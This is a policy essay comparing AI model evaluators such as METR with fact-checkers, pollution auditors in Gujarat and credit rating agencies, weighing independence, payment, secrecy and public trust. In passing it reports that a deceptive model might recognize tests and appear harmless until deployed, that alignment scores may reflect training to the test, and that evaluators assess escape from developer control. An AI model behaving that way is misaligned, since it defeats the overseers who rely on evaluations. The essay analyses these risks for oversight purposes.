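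Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. This seems to answer the charge that evaluators are too friendly to the companies they review, since competitors have little reason to go easy on each other. But they have an obvious reason to be unfair, and they would learn exactly the kind of secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Some people told Curi that the plan was unlikely to happen because the companies compete so fiercely.

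Rivals that review each other might also become lenient over time. If OpenAI reviews Anthropic in March and Anthropic reviews OpenAI in June, both could save themselves trouble by being gentle. Rivalry would also do little to counter shared beliefs, since many people at these companies come from the same research community as the evaluators.

**Government testers.** A government could give its testers the legal authority that Gyges finds missing, and no company could dismiss them. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, is responsible for this testing in the United States. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the center as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

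The center is supposed to be independent, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a president's staff can influence the center, opponents will suspect that it favors companies the president likes. Government testing could therefore replace a dispute about effective altruism with one about party politics. A fixed term for the center's director and a legal duty to publish would reduce that risk.

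A former Trump adviser made a simpler suggestion, which was to bring in the well-known programmer John Carmack. His reputation might impress people who distrust METR, but if 35 people are too few to check Anthropic, one person can't do it either. Changing the evaluators also wouldn't solve a problem that Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organization SaferAI, described to Curi: the companies' voluntary efforts depend on their goodwill.

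### Do the accusations follow party lines?

Accusations against American fact-checkers followed party lines, as Pew's 2019 survey showed. The critics of AI evaluators are harder to sort.

Some accusations that AI evaluators take sides come from the political right. The Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against limits on false information on social media, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* in 2026. It compares AI evaluators to the "censorship industry," the Foundation's name for the people and institutions that tried to impose such limits. The Foundation warns that a partisan class of experts is again presenting itself as neutral, and it criticizes METR's chief executive for supporting open borders.

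The Foundation's main example of someone who moved from social media to AI is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021, Ovadya suggested alternatives to banning Donald Trump from Facebook or restoring his account, such as delaying his posts or requiring experts to review them. In 2023, he joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for experiments in public participation. His work connects the two fields, but advising on grants is very different from testing models, so the example is weak evidence about evaluators. The Foundation also objects to the National Endowment for Democracy's work on AI. The Endowment helped fund the IFCN's creation, so people who already distrust fact-checkers may find the comparison persuasive.

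METR's tie to RAND can make METR look friendly to Anthropic or like part of the government, depending on what the critic already fears. Gyges treats RAND as a route by which effective altruists' money reached METR, while the Foundation emphasizes that RAND gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.

Other critics don't fit the pattern. Gyges wants real regulation and thinks METR is a poor substitute for it. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims," but also wants evaluators to follow stricter rules. The Republican White House is also divided, or at least inconsistent. Some of its officials distrust the evaluators, yet under its Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

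The views of a handful of officials and writers don't show what ordinary Republicans and Democrats think, however. Pew's question about fact-checkers would be a good model for a survey, but pollsters would first have to ask whether people had heard of AI evaluators, or many of the answers would be guesses. We would learn more from an experiment in which researchers showed people otherwise identical reports on an AI model, varying whether the report came from METR, Accenture or a government center and whether it called the model safe or dangerous. If Republicans and Democrats trusted METR equally when it called the model safe but not when it called it dangerous, they would be divided more by the conclusion than by the evaluator.

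## Where does the comparison break down?

Fact-checkers and AI evaluators both face accusations of bias, and both need something from large technology companies. But they do different work for different customers, so AI evaluators may not repeat the fact-checkers' history. Some differences make the evaluators' position look worse than the fact-checkers' was, and others make it look better. Auditors of polluting factories in India are a better guide to how an organization behaves when the company it judges is also its client.

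### Meta paid for verdicts on other people

Meta paid fact-checkers to rate its users' posts. Rating a vaccine hoax False may have annoyed the person who posted it, but it did Meta almost no harm. An AI company that lets evaluators in is having its own work judged. If they conclude that its best model is unsafe, the company may have to delay a release, and it may lose customers and investors.

There is little evidence that Meta influenced fact-checkers' verdicts, but Meta also had little reason to try, because it was paying them to judge posts on Facebook rather than Facebook itself. Its record would be more reassuring if it had paid them to judge, for example, whether Facebook was safe for teenagers.

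An AI company also has more to gain from a good verdict than Meta did. Fact-checkers rated posts by Meta's users, and those ratings didn't help Meta sell anything. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that AI evaluations are used as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

AI evaluators as a group are probably less likely than fact-checkers to be abandoned, but each of them faces more pressure over its conclusions. Meta could drop its American fact-checkers once it saw no benefit in keeping them. An AI company that wants to sell to hospitals and avoid stricter laws has a lasting reason to work with evaluators, but it would prefer lenient ones.

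That pressure is much weaker when an evaluator pays for its own tokens to test a model that is already on sale, but nobody can test a company's internal models this way.

### Readers can't repeat the work

Readers who doubt PolitiFact's verdict on Elizabeth Warren's claim about electricity bills can read the Bloomberg analysis and look up the federal price data, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

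Evaluators have been asking for more access, but better access doesn't automatically give the public better evidence. An evaluator could spend eleven weeks reading everything at a company and still publish only a conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure the results are useful, now that key companies have promised evaluators access.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. If two evaluators both reported appropriate access, a reader wouldn't know whether one had seen far more than the other.

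Evaluators also have a reason for secrecy that fact-checkers lack. Publishing a test can ruin it, because developers may train their next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. MINT Research reports that the makers of one safety benchmark, AILuminate, hold sets of prompts in reserve so they can rotate them. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement under which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Keeping prompts secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents the public from inspecting them.

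Readers who can't examine the evidence have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. An evaluator's friendships and donors therefore matter more than a fact-checker's, since a skeptic can ignore the fact-checker and check the sources. But PolitiFact's openness didn't end the accusations against it, so secrecy may make little difference to an evaluator's most hostile critics. Secrecy probably does the most harm among scientists and other readers who would change their minds if they saw good evidence.

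### A senator's post doesn't change when someone checks it

Fact-checkers mostly judge statements about things that have already happened. When McCullough checked Warren's number, the electricity prices were already on record. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model might escape its developer's control has no such record and has to infer what the model would do in situations that haven't happened yet. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognizes the test could appear harmless until people start using it.

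Evaluations also go out of date faster than fact-checks. PolitiFact's verdict on Warren's post should still be correct in 2036, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

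The contrast is weaker for some kinds of work. PolitiFact got into trouble over the origin of Covid because scientists hadn't settled the question, while an AI evaluator can easily check whether a model repaired a particular program. OpenAI divides the claims that evaluations test into three types: whether a model can plausibly do something, how well its safeguards withstand an attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. Evaluators can test all three today, though not always well, and none requires predicting whether next year's model will try to undermine its developer.

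Many of METR's donors care most about forecasts of whether a model is safe, and these forecasts make it hard for an evaluator to build a reputation for accuracy. PolitiFact withdrew its rating on the origin of Covid after eight months, but an evaluator that wrongly called a model safe might never find out, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years, or ever.

### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

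In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. Auditors need a standard to audit against. To write one for the risk of losing control of AI, people would first need a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well those efforts work. Cotra thinks we don't have a shared understanding of any of these.

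Cotra finds AI companies' own claims too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies also report scores on alignment tests, but a high score may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who come up with hypotheses and look for ways to test them. They should publish as much of their evidence as they can, for three reasons:

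- AI companies would learn from one another. Sharing safety methods privately with a competitor is difficult socially and legally, so companies mostly learn about each other's work from what they publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could help write the standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain than the companies' employees from rapid progress.
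- Readers could evaluate the evaluators. It is hard to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if both produce only a short statement that the risk is low.

Brundage and colleagues put more weight on trusted auditors. They argue that many important details should stay confidential and that outsiders would need experts to interpret them anyway. In other industries, auditors examine private records and publish conclusions that the public can rely on.

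I think Cotra has the better argument for now. Investors can rely on a financial audit without seeing the company's invoices, partly because accountants broadly agree on what counts as revenue. AI evaluators don't agree on how to measure the chance that a company will lose control of its AI, so their conclusions depend much more on personal judgment. If evaluators develop reliable methods, confidential audits will become more informative.

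Even METR finds it hard to meet Cotra's standard. Its report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code behind the analysis. Cotra still believed a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as someone who had worked on them. About six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its assessment of Anthropic but couldn't show readers most of its best evidence.

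Fact-checkers had more experience to draw on when they wrote their code. American journalists had been publishing ad watches since the early 1990s, so by 2016 they had been checking political claims for about 25 years. AI evaluators wrote AEF-1 while they were still working out how to do the tests. An evaluator could meet every condition in AEF-1 and be completely independent, yet use a method that doesn't work.

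### Few companies, but laws can bind them

PolitiFact can check any member of Congress without asking permission, and if one refuses to talk, there are more than 500 others. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and as long as they can choose whether to give evaluators access, evaluators are more vulnerable than fact-checkers to a single company's decision.

Governments can require AI companies to accept testing, but American free-speech law makes it very unlikely that they could do the same for fact-checking. Ohio once had something close to a government fact-checker. State law banned false statements about candidates, and an elections commission ruled on complaints. A federal court struck the law down in 2014, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The same constitutional protection helps fact-checkers when politicians want to silence them.

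Lawmakers are much more familiar with safety testing than with fact-checking. The Federation of American Scientists compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose makers can't simply declare them safe. Illinois and the EU have passed laws that bear on AI testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American public law, including government purchasing rules, provides a mandate and the authority for more rigorous evaluation.

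Legal authority isn't enough, though. In Tech Policy Press's *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023 recalls that the government needed teams working inside the leading AI companies. The small team it assembled had neither the money nor the access to work there.

A government may also keep its findings secret. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports that the United States has a secret framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. After the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, the government handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, less than METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

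A good testing law would give evaluators a more secure position than fact-checkers have ever had, because companies could no longer withdraw from testing. It would also be easier to enforce than many other safety laws, because it would cover far fewer companies. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, has to watch about 20,000 factories.

### Auditors paid by the polluters they inspect

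Researchers in Gujarat ran an unusually direct test of what happens when a company pays its own auditor. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting plants to commission yearly audits. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors.

The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, when a proper one should have cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

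Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for the new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
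- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. These checks revealed how bad the old system was. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. According to the repeat checks, 59% of the readings were above it. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, as this table shows:

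| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported much more honestly once their client could no longer choose or pay them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants where it worked under the new rules. This matters for the debate over AI evaluators, in which critics spend a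 lot of time on evaluators' friends and past jobs.

The plants also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity or water, in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was only slightly above. Accurate reports changed the behavior of the plants that had reason to fear punishment. Similarly, an AI company may ignore even an excellent evaluation if nobody can act on it.

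The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized that part. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors later.

### Could AI evaluation copy Gujarat?

Even Gujarat adopted only part of the experiment. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait three years for a court's permission. In 2015 it began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees. J-PAL reports that software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose them. But as of 2019 the regulator hadn't introduced the experiment's repeat visits. Without them, a plant can try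 to bribe whichever auditor it gets. Two other Indian states studied the system but made no changes.

The national rules for environmental audits that India adopted in 2025 assign auditors through a randomized process, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't mention the conflict of interest created by who pays the auditors.

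The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an AI clearinghouse that would also assign auditors to companies and use industry fees to pay for them. The fees would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, risked closure if they didn't submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, though some had closed or turned out not to need one.

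Assigning evaluators at random would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and an audit took about three days a year. Far fewer AI evaluators have the skills to examine a frontier company, and they need weeks to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated industries, longer assignments may work better than yearly ones. A three-year assignment that the company couldn't end would remove much of the evaluator's fear of losing access, although the two might become too friendly over that time.

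The biggest obstacle is the one Cotra describes. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, so if an auditor reported 140 and a college found 300, the regulator had good reason to suspect the auditor. But if one AI evaluator thinks the risk of losing control of a model is very low and another thinks it is high, nobody can say which deserves the bonus. Repeat checks would work better for narrow questions, such as whether a company's monitors catch a particular kind of attack, so those would be a sensible place to start.

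### Credit ratings are forecasts too

Like AI evaluators, and unlike Gujarat's auditors, credit rating agencies make predictions. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that this payment biases ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. These studies are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they suggest that big, well-known firms with reputations to protect can also be too lenient with their clients.

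In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. This makes it easier to give a bad rating, since the agency earns something even if the borrower takes its business elsewhere. But the borrower can still choose a more lenient agency next time.

Credit ratings are easier to score than forecasts of AI catastrophe. If an agency rates 1,000 bonds as having a 1% chance of default and 50 of them default, it was too optimistic. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a critic thinks the chance is 10%, and no catastrophe happens, which both considered likely. Someone who thought at first that they were equally likely to be right should now give the evaluator a 52% chance (99 ÷ 189). At that rate, it would take a very long time to find out whether evaluators were too lenient.

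### What only fact-checking can show

The Gujarat audits and the rating agencies are better guides than fact-checking to what happens when an organization pays for a verdict on itself, because the verdicts in Meta's program were about other people. They show that the money can bias verdicts, that certificates and limits on repeat business may not prevent this, and that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help a lot.

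Unlike fact-checkers, Gujarat's auditors didn't need the public to believe them, because their main reader was a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Rating agencies have a similar advantage, since financial rules in many countries give their ratings an official role. The agencies stayed in business after 2008, even though many of their top ratings on mortgage securities had proved badly wrong. A fact-checker would struggle to survive a similar loss of reputation, because it has little else to offer.

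Fact-checkers had to earn their authority. Reporters cited them, a prize jury honored them, and eventually a large company enforced their ratings. They still lost much of their standing with Republicans, and then the company's American business, although no study had shown that they were generally inaccurate. A fairer system of payment wouldn't have prevented these losses, because their critics mainly objected to which claims they checked and what they concluded.

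Most AI evaluators are closer to this position than to that of Gujarat's auditors. METR can't stop a company from releasing a model, so its reports matter only if employees, customers, journalists or politicians take them seriously. Mandatory audits would reduce this dependence on public opinion but not remove it. If enough voters in Illinois saw AI auditors as partisan, their legislators could repeal the audit law, even if it had protected the auditors well from the companies.
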